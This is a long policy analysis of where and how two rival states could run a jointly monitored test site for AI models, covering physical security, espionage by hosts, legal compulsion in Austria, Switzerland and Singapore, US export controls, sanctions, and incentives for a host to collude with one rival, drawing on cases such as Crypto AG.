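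The best protection is to keep as little as possible in the building. If A's weights are there only during tests, and the site runs four ten-day tests a year, the host has 40 days a year to seize them instead of 365. During those 40 days the rivals would depend on their wipe rights. Harack and colleagues also mention hardware that disables itself when someone removes it from its expected configuration. This would make stolen chips less useful. However, a false alarm could destroy a very expensive rack, and a state's engineers might be able to bypass the mechanism.

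Wiping a drive doesn't erase copies the host has already made. Customs officers could copy an encrypted drive at the airport and keep the copy in case someone breaks the encryption years later. If the couriers never let the drives out of their sight, the host would have to take them by force, and the rivals would at least know.

### Hosts that attack, tolerate or prevent spying

Some evidence suggests that host states spy on their guests. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption of the videoconferencing system at UN headquarters in New York. The report is fairly strong evidence because it relied on internal documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The United States isn't a neutral host, but it had promised the UN inviolable premises, much as Austria later promised the IAEA.

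In other cases an outside state appears to have spied while the host failed to stop it. In June 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that it had found advanced malware at venues of the talks on Iran's nuclear programme, which the press reported were three European hotels. Kaspersky's published technical analysis is strong evidence of the malware, but there is little evidence of who planted it. Kaspersky named no state, while outside experts suspected Israel, which denied involvement. Swiss and Austrian authorities opened investigations only after the malware was in place.

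Three years later, the Austrian newspaper Der Standard and the magazine Profil reported on a leaked list of about 2,000 targets in Austria. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had reportedly monitored them between 1999 and 2006. The targets included the IAEA and other international organisations in Vienna. The list's specific telephone and fax numbers and e-mail addresses make the report credible, but an outsider can't tell how much the BND collected. Strong encryption would prevent most of this kind of spying at an AI site, but spies could still learn from the timing and volume of messages.

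It is often hard to tell whether a host in such cases was unaware of the espionage or chose to ignore it. A host may also go from tolerating espionage to taking part in it. Switzerland was suspected of this after it emerged that American and German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

The Netherlands provides the best example of prevention. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in The Hague. Their hire car, parked next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had equipment in the boot for breaking into wireless networks. The Dutch expelled them and, in October, published their names and photographs of the equipment. Russia denied the accusation, but the evidence is much stronger than in the other cases because the Dutch seized the equipment.

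The OPCW could hardly have caught the spies alone, since its guards can't follow cars around The Hague. But an intelligence service that can find an antenna hidden beside a building would also know where to place its own. A and B would want a host that is good at catching spies, even though the same skill would make it a greater threat to them.

### Does Austrian law punish spying on the site?

As of mid-November 2026, spying on an international body in Austria is a crime only if it also harms Austria. Section 256 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who sets up, runs or supports a secret intelligence service to the detriment of Austria. The penalty is six months to five years in prison, according to JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs* (2025). A 2023 motion in the Austrian Parliament objected that spying on other states or on organisations such as the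 IAEA was therefore not punishable. A spy who hacked a computer could still face ordinary criminal charges, but one who only recruited informants might not.

Austria has been slow to reform its espionage law. The Justice Ministry told the Austrian Parliament that talks between ministries had begun in April 2024. An earlier attempt failed because the conservative ÖVP linked it to a controversial power to monitor messaging services, according to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* (2026). Parliament approved that power in summer 2025, and the ministry finished a draft espionage law in March 2026. News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026) reported that the draft was still in coalition talks in August. The government agreed on a text on 11 November and sent it out for review, so it was not yet law.

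Austria's draft law would punish spying on EU bodies and on international organisations based in Austria with up to five years in prison, and spying against Austria itself with up to ten. The draft also covers sabotage for foreign powers and the recruitment of "throwaway agents", whom foreign services often find on social media and pay for small jobs, according to *Spione müssen mit der vollen Härte des Rechtsstaats rechnen* (2026), a statement from the SPÖ, a governing party. One such job might be photographing a facility, a natural first step in spying on an AI site.

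Whether the new offence would protect the site depends on the site's legal form. A treaty body with its seat in Vienna, or a new unit of the IAEA, should qualify as an international organisation. A temporary site that A and B held directly probably wouldn't, so a prosecutor would have to show that the spying harmed Austria. The draft would make this easier, because it counts damage to Austria's reputation, security, prosperity or other specific and significant interests. The FPÖ, an opposition party, quotes this definition in *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026) and argues that it is vague enough for the authorities to use against journalists and politicians. If the government narrowed the definition in response, a temporary site might lose this protection.

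The law would do little to protect the site from Austria itself. An Austrian intelligence officer who copied B's tasks on orders would be acting for Austria, so section 256 would hardly apply. The new offence might technically apply, but a prosecutor would have to charge an officer of the state's own intelligence service, probably using secret evidence that the service controlled. A and B could ask Austria to make it an explicit crime for its officials to spy on the site, and to let A's and B's inspectors give evidence, but they would still need an Austrian prosecutor willing to bring the case.

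## Who could be legally forced to hand over secrets?

A government that wants the site's secrets can use legal compulsion, which means a court order, warrant, licence condition or sanction that forces someone to disclose data or withdraw a service. A host-country agreement like the two in Vienna protects the organisation, its building and its archives from such orders by the host. But most of the other people who know about the site or supply what it needs have no immunity. The agreement also binds only the host, so the rivals' courts and ministries can still act against anyone within their reach.

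### One order, six recipients

Suppose the site is in Vienna and has the same terms as the CTBTO. A blackout hits part of Austria, and a prosecutor suspects that someone caused it with attack software stolen from B's tasks. The prosecutor obtains an order for every record of the latest test and sends the order to six recipients.

| Recipient | What it holds | Does immunity apply? | Law behind the order |
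|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Test records and access logs | Yes for the organisation (sections 16 and 24), no for a hired company | Austrian criminal procedure |
| Locally hired engineer | What they remember | Yes for official acts if salaried (sections 45 and 49), no if paid by the hour | Austrian criminal procedure |
| Power company | Meter readings | No | Austrian criminal procedure |
| Chip vendor | Serial numbers, repair and attestation records | No | Mainly the vendor's home law |
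| Freight carrier | Crates and delivery records | Yes for the organisation's crates (section 24), no for the carrier's records | Austrian law and the law of each transit country |
| Telecoms provider | Traffic and connection records | Yes for official communications (section 20), no for the provider itself | Austrian telecoms and criminal law, and EU law |

The organisation can ignore the order, but it may have hired a company to run its computers. Section 24 protects the organisation's property "by whomsoever held", so the prosecutor couldn't seize its servers from the company. The section doesn't protect the company's own shift rotas and repair notes, so the contract should make every log the organisation's property as soon as someone writes it.

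Whether the engineer has immunity depends largely on how they are paid. Locally recruited hourly workers don't have officials' immunity, so an engineer hired that way would be an ordinary witness, and a confidentiality clause wouldn't excuse them from answering. The site can easily avoid this by paying everyone a salary. It could also give outside technicians specific missions, because the agreement treats people on authorised missions as "experts" with the privileges of UN experts (sections 1(l) and 52).

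The power company has to hand over its meter readings if legally ordered to. Large Austrian customers normally have meters that take a reading every 15 minutes, so a ten-day test would produce 960 readings. These would reveal when the test ran unless the site kept its chips busy when they would otherwise be idle.

An Austrian order has little direct force against a chip vendor in California, so the prosecutor would normally ask the American authorities for help. An American court could compel the vendor directly, and might demand more than records. In 2016 the US government obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go. The equivalent here would be an order to sign a harmful update for the site's chips. The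 site should refuse all updates during a test and otherwise install only those that both rivals have examined.

A freight carrier's records would show when drives arrived and where they came from. If the lorry crossed Germany, a German court could also demand those records. Austrian law requires the telecoms provider to help with lawful surveillance, but the host-country agreement forbids Austria to intercept the site's official communications. The provider might not know which rule takes priority, so the government should tell it in advance.

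Section 9 of the CTBTO agreement also exposes any liability insurer the organisation has, because an injured visitor can sue the insurer directly in an Austrian court. The insurer's file might contain photographs or a plan of the server room.

### What the hosts' authorities can demand

In Switzerland, the Intelligence Service Act lets the federal intelligence service tap communications, hide microphones in private rooms, break into computers and search premises. Each operation needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court and then from the defence minister, who must consult the foreign and justice ministers. Inviolability should protect the site from such operations, but not a supplier's office. Under Article 25, the service can also require commercial carriers to answer questions about particular transports and private operators of security cameras to hand over recordings, both without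 court approval. It has to link each request to a concrete threat such as espionage, which it could easily do for a site that holds so many secrets.

Switzerland's law on the surveillance of post and telecommunications requires telecoms companies to keep connection records for six months and remove any encryption they have added themselves. They can't remove encryption that A and B apply before the data reaches the network. The intelligence service can also search traffic on cables that cross the border. In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that these searches lacked adequate safeguards, but gave lawmakers five years to fix this. The operators of a site with a data link to two foreign capitals would have to assume that the searches continue in the meantime.

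Austria's 2025 law on monitoring messages lets the domestic intelligence service secretly install software on a suspect's device and read encrypted messages there. It applies to suspected terrorism, other serious attacks on the constitutional order, and espionage, and a court must approve each case. When parliament passed the law, the government expected to start using it in 2027.

The law shouldn't allow Austria to access the site's own machines, but an engineer's private phone would be less protected. If the engineer received both family and work messages on it, only the work messages would have a claim to protection, and the software would have to read them all to tell which was which. Staff should therefore keep their work off private phones. The draft espionage law could increase this risk, since a broader definition of espionage might give the service more grounds to monitor the people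 the law is meant to protect.

Orders can also come from other EU countries. Since August 2026, the EU's electronic evidence regulation has allowed a prosecutor or court in one participating member state to order a communications or data storage provider in another to hand over evidence. The provider normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A French order could therefore go straight to the site's Austrian telecoms provider. Austria can refuse on grounds of immunity when the French authorities have to notify it, but some orders need no notification. The host-country agreement should require Austria to tell providers that the site's data is immune, so that they raise the objection themselves.

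Singapore's powers over computers are more direct. Section 39 of its Criminal Procedure Code lets police investigating a serious offence access any computer, in Singapore or abroad, that they reasonably suspect contains evidence. Under section 40, they can require anyone who has a decryption key to provide it, if the Public Prosecutor authorises this. A person who refuses can go to prison for up to three years. The Cybersecurity Act also lets investigators demand information about threats and a minister order emergency measures. A site that runs real attacks on grid software might well prompt such an investigation.

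Singapore can exempt an international organisation from much of this by issuing an order under its immunities law for such organisations. A temporary site that A and B held directly might need its own law. That would take longer but probably be safer, because a government can usually change an order more easily than a law.

### Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code

B's inspectors could break Swiss law by carrying out inspections at a Swiss site. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who, without permission, performs a public authority's task on Swiss soil for a foreign state. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison, with at least a year in prison in serious cases. Questioning staff and collecting evidence of a treaty violation could easily count as such a task. A's consent would not make the inspections legal, because the article protects Swiss sovereignty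 rather than A.

The Swiss government can authorise such acts. The host-country agreement should do this in advance and list what inspectors may do, including interviewing staff, sealing machines and taking records away. If it covered only "inspections", an inspector who wanted to interview someone during a dispute might need new permission first.

Article 271 could also protect the site. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an asset manager who had handed client files to the US Justice Department. A Swiss contractor that received an American demand for the site's logs would have good reason not to collect them. However, the article covers only acts on Swiss soil. If the contractor's parent company had remote access from California, it could copy the logs without anyone acting in Switzerland. The article also doesn't stop the Swiss authorities from acting themselves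 or giving another state permission to act.

### The rivals' laws inside the host state

The best-known American law of this kind, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. It doesn't give American officials a right to enter a foreign building. Investigators normally need a warrant based on a suspected crime to obtain the content of files, though American intelligence law provides other, secret ways to get it.

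The CLOUD Act would matter most if the site used an American company for cloud storage or e-mail. An independent organisation that ran its own machines probably wouldn't count as a provider under the act, and neither would a company that only sold it chips. An ordinary subpoena could still force the seller to hand over its records, though. A provider that held encrypted files but no key could hand over only the encrypted files, because the act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt them.

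Providers can object that an order conflicts with foreign law, but they can use the act's special procedure for this only if the foreign state has a suitable agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while Switzerland, Austria and Singapore don't appear to. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU when that access would break EU or national law. Model weights would usually be non-personal data. An American provider in Vienna might then have to break either American or European law, and A would be unwise to rely on it choosing to break American law.

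China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. The duty to assist has no clear geographical limit, although Chinese officials deny that the law obliges companies to spy abroad. Another article requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but a company would find it hard to challenge a request before an independent court.

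These laws change little for A's and B's inspectors, who already work for their governments, but they matter more for staff who are supposed to be neutral. If a Chinese citizen maintained the cameras or an American company managed the access cards, their government could lawfully order them to help it. The neutral staff and the main contractors should therefore come from neither state, though this may be impossible for chip suppliers.

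### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Sanctions can disrupt an international body without anyone entering its premises. The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, is based in The Hague. Trump ordered sanctions against its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that Khan then lost access to a Microsoft e-mail account and had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

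Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ever stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that the company stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected. A Microsoft director later told a British parliamentary committee that the court itself had decided to turn off the e-mail. The company then asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

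It is therefore unclear who made the decision, but on either account, a sanction against one person led to that person losing a basic service. The court responded by planning to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies, financial services and the dollar, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. According to a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the US Treasury issued a licence the same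 day that lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no end date. If that is right, the court can keep its software for now, but only with the permission of the US government, which wants to dismantle it.

The Netherlands, as host, has limited power to help the court. One option is the EU's blocking statute, which could forbid European companies to comply with the American sanctions. Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". Even the statute couldn't make an American company in the United States keep serving the court.

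The United States wouldn't normally sanction an AI site that it had helped to set up, but it might if the agreement was collapsing. That is also when A and B would most need working machines to wipe their data. The site should therefore be able to run for several months without a foreign bank, software licence or online attestation service, and it should test this by disconnecting from them.

### Export controls on chips and weights

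The site can't open without chips, and the best ones are subject to American export law. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who may receive them. If the United States is one of the rivals, it can delay the site, refuse it spare parts or set conditions for its use. China does not have comparable power over the hardware, although it restricts exports of some AI technology and could hold back its own companies' models.

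Weights are currently easier to send than chips. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export classification for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The bureau never enforced the wider rule containing this requirement. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 removes the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An American model could still fall under other controls, for example if it was built for military use, and Washington could restore the licence requirement at any time.

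The new rule makes chips harder to obtain. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a data centre abroad could serve Chinese customers remotely. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre, wherever it is, that will provide a significant volume of computing power "to or for" an entity headquartered in China. The licence requirement also applies if a centre starts serving such customers later, and to foreign-made servers that contain covered American chips.

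Singapore has an extra problem, because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever the customer is. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An international organisation wouldn't qualify for the exemption. This part of the rule applies to five countries, which don't include Switzerland or Austria.

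### Would the rule catch tests of Chinese models?

If China is A and the United States is B, a Chinese company's model runs for ten days on American chips in Vienna. The company can't choose what the chips do and receives only a verdict, so a lawyer could argue that the computing is done for the Verifier.

The rule's wording makes this risky. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access, and says the bureau wants to control computing power that could run advanced models as well as train them. The company's model would run on the chips, and the company might have to pass the evaluation before deploying it. A cautious exporter would assume the rule applied. The same question could arise when China tests an American model, because the chips would carry out tasks for a Chinese agency.

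A small site could avoid the question, because the rule applies only above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation the chips can do per second. A ten-day test would therefore presumably count the same as a year's use. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes an earlier rule that puts NVIDIA's H200 in a class below 21,000 units per chip, so reaching the threshold would take more than about 570 H200s. NVIDIA's specifications imply roughly 15,800 units per H200, or about 760 chips. For the newer B200, at about 36,000 units, the threshold is about 330 chips.

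The trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen chips would hold one copy, with memory left over for running it. A site that ran 20 copies at once would need 320 chips, which total about 5.1 million units, less than half the threshold. A model ten times as large might need 160 chips per copy, and a site that ran five copies would then exceed the threshold. A site that repeated part of A's training to check its records might also exceed it.

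The bureau also counts together the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as one. An air-gapped site's chips would be counted separately, so the air gap has a legal advantage as well as security benefits.

The exporter might need a licence even if the site stayed below the threshold. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed an older rule that advanced chips for entities headquartered in China need a licence. The rule applies regardless of the number of chips, so if China bought half the site's chips to have an equal share in it, the exporter might need a licence for even one of them. It would be simpler for the organisation to own all the chips, provided China could inspect them as thoroughly as if they were its own.

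A site in Switzerland or Austria with a few hundred chips, owned by a neutral organisation, would therefore probably not need a licence under the new data-centre rule. A larger site probably would, and a site in Singapore would need one at any size. The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications under this rule case by case, and an application for a test that the US government had agreed to would be strong. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions through third countries, which a jointly monitored test wouldn't do.

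Even so, the exporter and the host would want a written answer first. Stan reports that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. A small state would be unlikely to risk that by relying on its own reading of the words "to or for".

### Remedies and their limits

**Waivers.** A and B could promise not to use their own laws to obtain the site's secrets from anyone. A promise by the US president could stop federal prosecutors from seeking a warrant, but it wouldn't bind a state prosecutor or a private company that sued one of the site's suppliers. An act of Congress or a treaty that American courts can apply directly could bind them, though a later Congress could override it. In China, the promise would hold only as long as the leadership wanted to keep it.

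**Advance licences.** The United States should license the chips, spare parts and repair services before A commits to the site. It could also issue a sanctions licence that would take effect if it ever sanctioned the organisation. American export licences normally last four years, but the bureau can suspend or revoke them, so keeping spares in the building is better than having a right to order them. If one chip in ten failed each year, the 320-chip site would need about 130 spares to last four years. The total of 450 H200s would still be well below the threshold.

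The conditions of such licences could make the site unworkable. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the terms expected for American chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which include US inspection rights and a ban on Chinese technology and personnel. The same ban at a neutral site would exclude China's inspectors. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), a US licence for chips going to China can require an independent laboratory to check each shipment before it leaves the United States. If the bureau wanted a similar check on the neutral site's chips, China would need a representative present, because someone could alter the chips in the laboratory.

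The treaty could require the rival states to let their companies serve the site, and each supplier could sign matching commitments. Chavez describes a partial precedent in the agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The US and UAE governments contributed to the negotiations, and the agreement provides for a joint compliance committee, financial penalties and arbitration in London. But penalties can't undo the copying of a model, and a company must still obey its own country's courts, whatever its contract says. The supplier could promise to report every order to both rivals, though a secrecy order might forbid that. It is safer to give suppliers as little information as possible.

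If A and B keep their decryption keys at home between tests, nobody at the site can hand them over during that time, even under a court order. This would greatly weaken an order like the one under Singapore's section 40, which can only make people hand over keys they have. Diplomats should bring the keys to the site, because the host can't arrest diplomats or make them testify.

The keys have to be inside the machine during a test, so A and B would still depend on the host state to respect the site's immunity until it ends. Afterwards, they may want to keep an encrypted record in case they dispute the verdict. They could split the record's key between their two capitals, so that no court in the host state could obtain the whole key from anyone there.

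## How could the host collude with one rival?

A host that colludes, secretly helping one rival against the other, is more dangerous than one that spies only for itself, because its partner can supply what it lacks. A state with a large AI industry has engineers who know how to attack the chips, and it already has an inspector in the building. If nobody may enter the server room without an inspector from each rival, a host working alone has to get past two inspectors, while a host working with state A (the Prover in the power-grid example) has to get past only the one from state B (the Verifier).

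One rival could win the host's help by offering money, advanced chips or military protection. It could also use threats, since a small state might help a large one just to avoid tariffs.

### Leaks and false verdicts

A colluding host could leak A's weights to B, leak B's tasks to A, or falsify the verdict for either of them.

| What the host does | Who gains | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A's weights to B | B has A's model without training it | Almost none, though B's later models may resemble A's |
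| Gives B's tasks to A | A learns which flaws B knows and can train its model to fail on them | A may suddenly repair those flaws in its own grid |
| Turns a fail into a pass | A can deploy a forbidden model | A repeat of the test would contradict the verdict |
| Turns a pass into a fail | B can delay A's model or justify leaving the agreement | A repeat of the test would contradict the verdict |

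Leaked weights are the hardest to trace, because copying leaves the original in place. B could run the stolen model inside its own intelligence service for years, and A would have nothing to examine. Leaked tasks are somewhat easier to detect. B could hold back half of its tasks for a later test. If A's model solved 5% of the tasks the host had handled and 40% of equally hard tasks the host hadn't handled, B would have good reason to suspect a leak.

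A false verdict leaves better evidence than other forms of collusion. If both states have made cryptographic commitments to their files, another site can check that it has the same model and tasks, then rerun the test. The state that gained from the false verdict could refuse a repeat, but refusing would look suspicious. A host that wants to hide its collusion would therefore rather leak information than falsify a verdict, and the best-documented case of collusion by a neutral country involved leaking.

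### Crypto AG

Governments encrypted their messages with cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. The fullest official account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), an inquiry report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services.

Crypto AG began making its encryption machines in Switzerland in the 1950s, and American intelligence exploited them with the consent of the company's Swedish owner. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND became its joint owners, under the code name MINERVA. The Germans pulled out at the end of 1993 and the Americans carried on. The company exported both strong and weak machines, and anyone who knew how the weak ones worked could break their encryption with a realistic amount of effort.

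The Swiss police came close to the truth more than once. In 1977 the company's former head of development told them that it belonged to German and American intelligence and built weaknesses into its machines on their orders. It took the army's signals office until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, although the circuits didn't match the user manual. By then the police had shelved the idea of a criminal investigation.

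The next chance came through Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman whom Iran had jailed for nine months on suspicion of spying. He returned in January 1993, the company dismissed him that spring, and journalists took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two said that machines had been manipulated, and the police could trace the ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. In their final report, in May 1995, the police admitted that they still did not know who the true owners were.

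Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak encryption machines. When the police asked, the service replied that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. It wanted to read the weak machines' traffic itself, so it collected technical details and customer lists. After the service became a civilian office in 2001, it kept this access only because the Americans agreed to share. The Swiss parliament's Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation therefore treats the later years as cooperation between the Swiss and American services, and finds that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what the company did.

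Inside the service, only the head and one or two others knew about it at any one time. No defence minister learned of it until August 2019, and the oversight committee heard nothing, even at its hearings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009. In 2017 a staff member offered the director of the successor service a written note on the matter, but he refused to take it.

The secret came out through a history of the operation, nearly a hundred pages long, which the Americans compiled after 2000 with help from the Germans. Journalists obtained a copy and published extracts in February 2020. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry opened within days and demanded the service's own files, which had been found in a converted bunker before the end of 2019. They had survived partly because a new director stopped the destruction of files in 2001. Joint ownership had stayed hidden for 50 years, and Swiss knowledge of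 it for about 26.

### Crypto AG and Switzerland today

The inquiry is strong evidence that a neutral state's intelligence service can work with one side for decades without its own government knowing. The committee had the service's files and questioned 32 current and former officials, and its findings embarrassed its own country. The inquiry is weaker evidence that the Swiss government would break a promise, because no minister appears to have chosen the policy. The customers had also bought their machines from a private company and had no treaty with Switzerland, whereas A and B would have a signed agreement with the host state.

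Supervision has improved since then. The defence minister's meetings with the intelligence director have been minuted since 2014, and the service must report its operations and human sources to the minister every year. However, the Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the government's reply to the inquiry, concedes that the Crypto AG operation was never included in this reporting because the few who knew about it had kept it to themselves. Better reporting requirements would not have helped much when those people were withholding the information.

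Swiss law is a more concrete problem. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, a parliamentary oversight committee, concluded in 2020 that the Swiss intelligence service may still work with a foreign service to spy on other countries through a company in Switzerland. The Swiss service's participation makes spying from Swiss soil legal even where it would be a crime if the foreign service acted alone. The committee wanted the Bundesrat, the Swiss cabinet, to be told of any such operation involving a Swiss company and to set criteria for deciding on it. The Bundesrat accepted this in part, but preferred criteria based on political importance to a rule about companies.

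A and B would want something stricter: a clause in the host-country agreement that bans any joint operation against the site, and a matching rule in Swiss law. An amendment to the Intelligence Service Act, which was before the National Council in its 2026 summer session, offers an opportunity to add that rule (Bundesversammlung, *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst*, 2026). According to news.save.ch's *Revision of the Intelligence Service Act*, the first package deals with information gathering, data retention and supervision, and a second will deal mainly with cyber threats.

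The case is well documented because a parliament investigated it and published its findings. It doesn't show that Switzerland is an unusually bad host. Other possible hosts may have colluded less, or their collusion may just be less public.

### When would a host be tempted?

A simple model helps to organise the question. Let G be what the host gains by colluding, d the chance that someone exposes it, and L what it loses if that happens. A host that weighs only these three is tempted when

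G > d × L.

Crypto AG gives a rough idea of d. If the chance of exposure was the same every year, a secret that lasts 26 years suggests about 4% a year, or 18% over five years. The true figure may be lower, because this estimate uses a single operation that was exposed, and nobody can count the ones that are still secret.

L also turned out to be small. The Bundesrat reported in 2021 that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's foreign policy or credibility, and that other states had hardly reacted. The government had an interest in saying so, but the claim is believable. Most of the customers could do little to Switzerland, and some may have preferred not to draw attention to what they had lost. At an AI site, the victim would be one of the two most powerful states in the world, so L would be far larger.

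The model's main weakness is that it treats the host as one person. In Switzerland, a handful of intelligence officers enjoyed the gain, while the whole country risked the loss. Suppose that G is 5, L is 100 and d is 0.18. The government weighs a gain of 5 against an expected loss of 18 and stays honest. An intelligence service that expects to suffer only a tenth of the loss weighs 5 against 1.8 and colludes. Penalties should therefore also reach the people who decide, for example by making collusion a criminal offence for officials, with no defence of superior orders.

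Raising L alone is expensive. If a stolen model is worth €1 billion to the host and d is 0.18, the host must stand to lose more than €5.6 billion if caught. No small state would put that much in escrow. Most of the loss would have to come from damage to its reputation, which is worth more to a country that already earns part of its income from hosting international organisations. If the rivals could raise d to 0.5, a loss of €2 billion would be enough.

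The rivals' own sensors would raise d by giving the host fewer chances to act unseen, and staff who can report safely would raise it by making a secret harder to keep. But Crypto AG had a whistleblower in 1977, and his claim wasn't confirmed for more than four decades. The police couldn't examine the right machine in time, and later the one Swiss office that knew the answer withheld it. A and B should therefore be able to take away any machine at the site and dismantle it, without asking the host to investigate itself.

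A free press probably also helps deter collusion. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception is riskier for democratic mediators because their media are more likely to uncover it. Crypto AG fits this argument only loosely. Journalists did expose the company, but they had been asking about it since the early 1990s, and a leaked foreign document finally settled the matter.

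The penalty should not be so harsh that it deters the host from reporting a leak. A government that discovers that one of its officers has leaked a file would have a strong reason to hide the leak if the penalty were the same for confessing as for being caught. The agreement could promise much milder consequences to a host that reports a leak within, say, three days. Prompt reporting would also give the victim time to change its tasks or keys.

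### Would a strictly neutral host be more honest?

Research on mediators gives a reason to doubt it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2002), a working paper that became a journal article the next year, describes a mediator who tells one side how determined its opponent is to fight. The mediator faces no penalty for lying, so its honesty depends on whether it has a reason to lie. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war, and not about the terms of the settlement, will always say that the opponent is determined, because that makes the listener ask for less. The listener knows this and ignores the mediator's claim.

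Kydd illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's rulers truthfully that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They didn't believe him, since Washington would have said the same either way. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević to give way over Kosovo. Russia sided with Serbia, so a Russian warning that NATO was ready to invade was believable. (Other things had changed by then, including months of bombing, so the comparison is suggestive at best.)

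A neutral host could be in the position of Kydd's peace-loving mediator. It wants the agreement to survive, and a failed test might end it, so it would not need a bribe to report a fail as a pass. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's model is forbidden. If the host would announce a pass whatever the result, B should still think 10% after hearing "pass", and the test would have been a waste of money.

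B would find a pass for A's model more convincing from a host that leans towards B, and A would more readily accept a fail from a host that leans towards A. If two hosts with opposite leanings agreed, their verdict would be more persuasive than one from two strictly neutral hosts. But a host that leans towards B is also the most likely to leak A's weights to B.

Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* reaches a different result for mediators who try to convince two sides that they can trust each other. Strong bias makes such a mediator ineffective, and so does caring only about cooperation. In a single encounter, only a mediator with moderate views and a real stake in the issue can build trust. The wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference, which is again the effect of L. Building trust is closer to giving an arms-control verdict than warning about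 war is, so the case for choosing biased hosts is weak.

Both models concern statements that the listener can't check. A better remedy is to have a machine that both rivals have inspected sign the verdict and send it to both governments, so the host doesn't have to report anything. The host's honesty then matters only to the extent that it can tamper with the machine.

### Supervisors who side with the supervised

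Economists have studied a similar problem inside companies. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working-paper version of a 1986 article, considers an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The worker makes parts, and the supervisor checks a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment, he doesn't have to pay extra for honest reports, because a supervisor on a fixed wage gains nothing by lying.

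This arrangement fails once the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. The supervisor reports too few faults, the worker collects the bonus for good work, and the two share it. In Tirole's example the owner has no other information about quality, so the reports become worthless and the owner is better off without a supervisor. The owner does better if a result that depends on true quality can be seen later, because the owner can then tie the supervisor's pay to that result.

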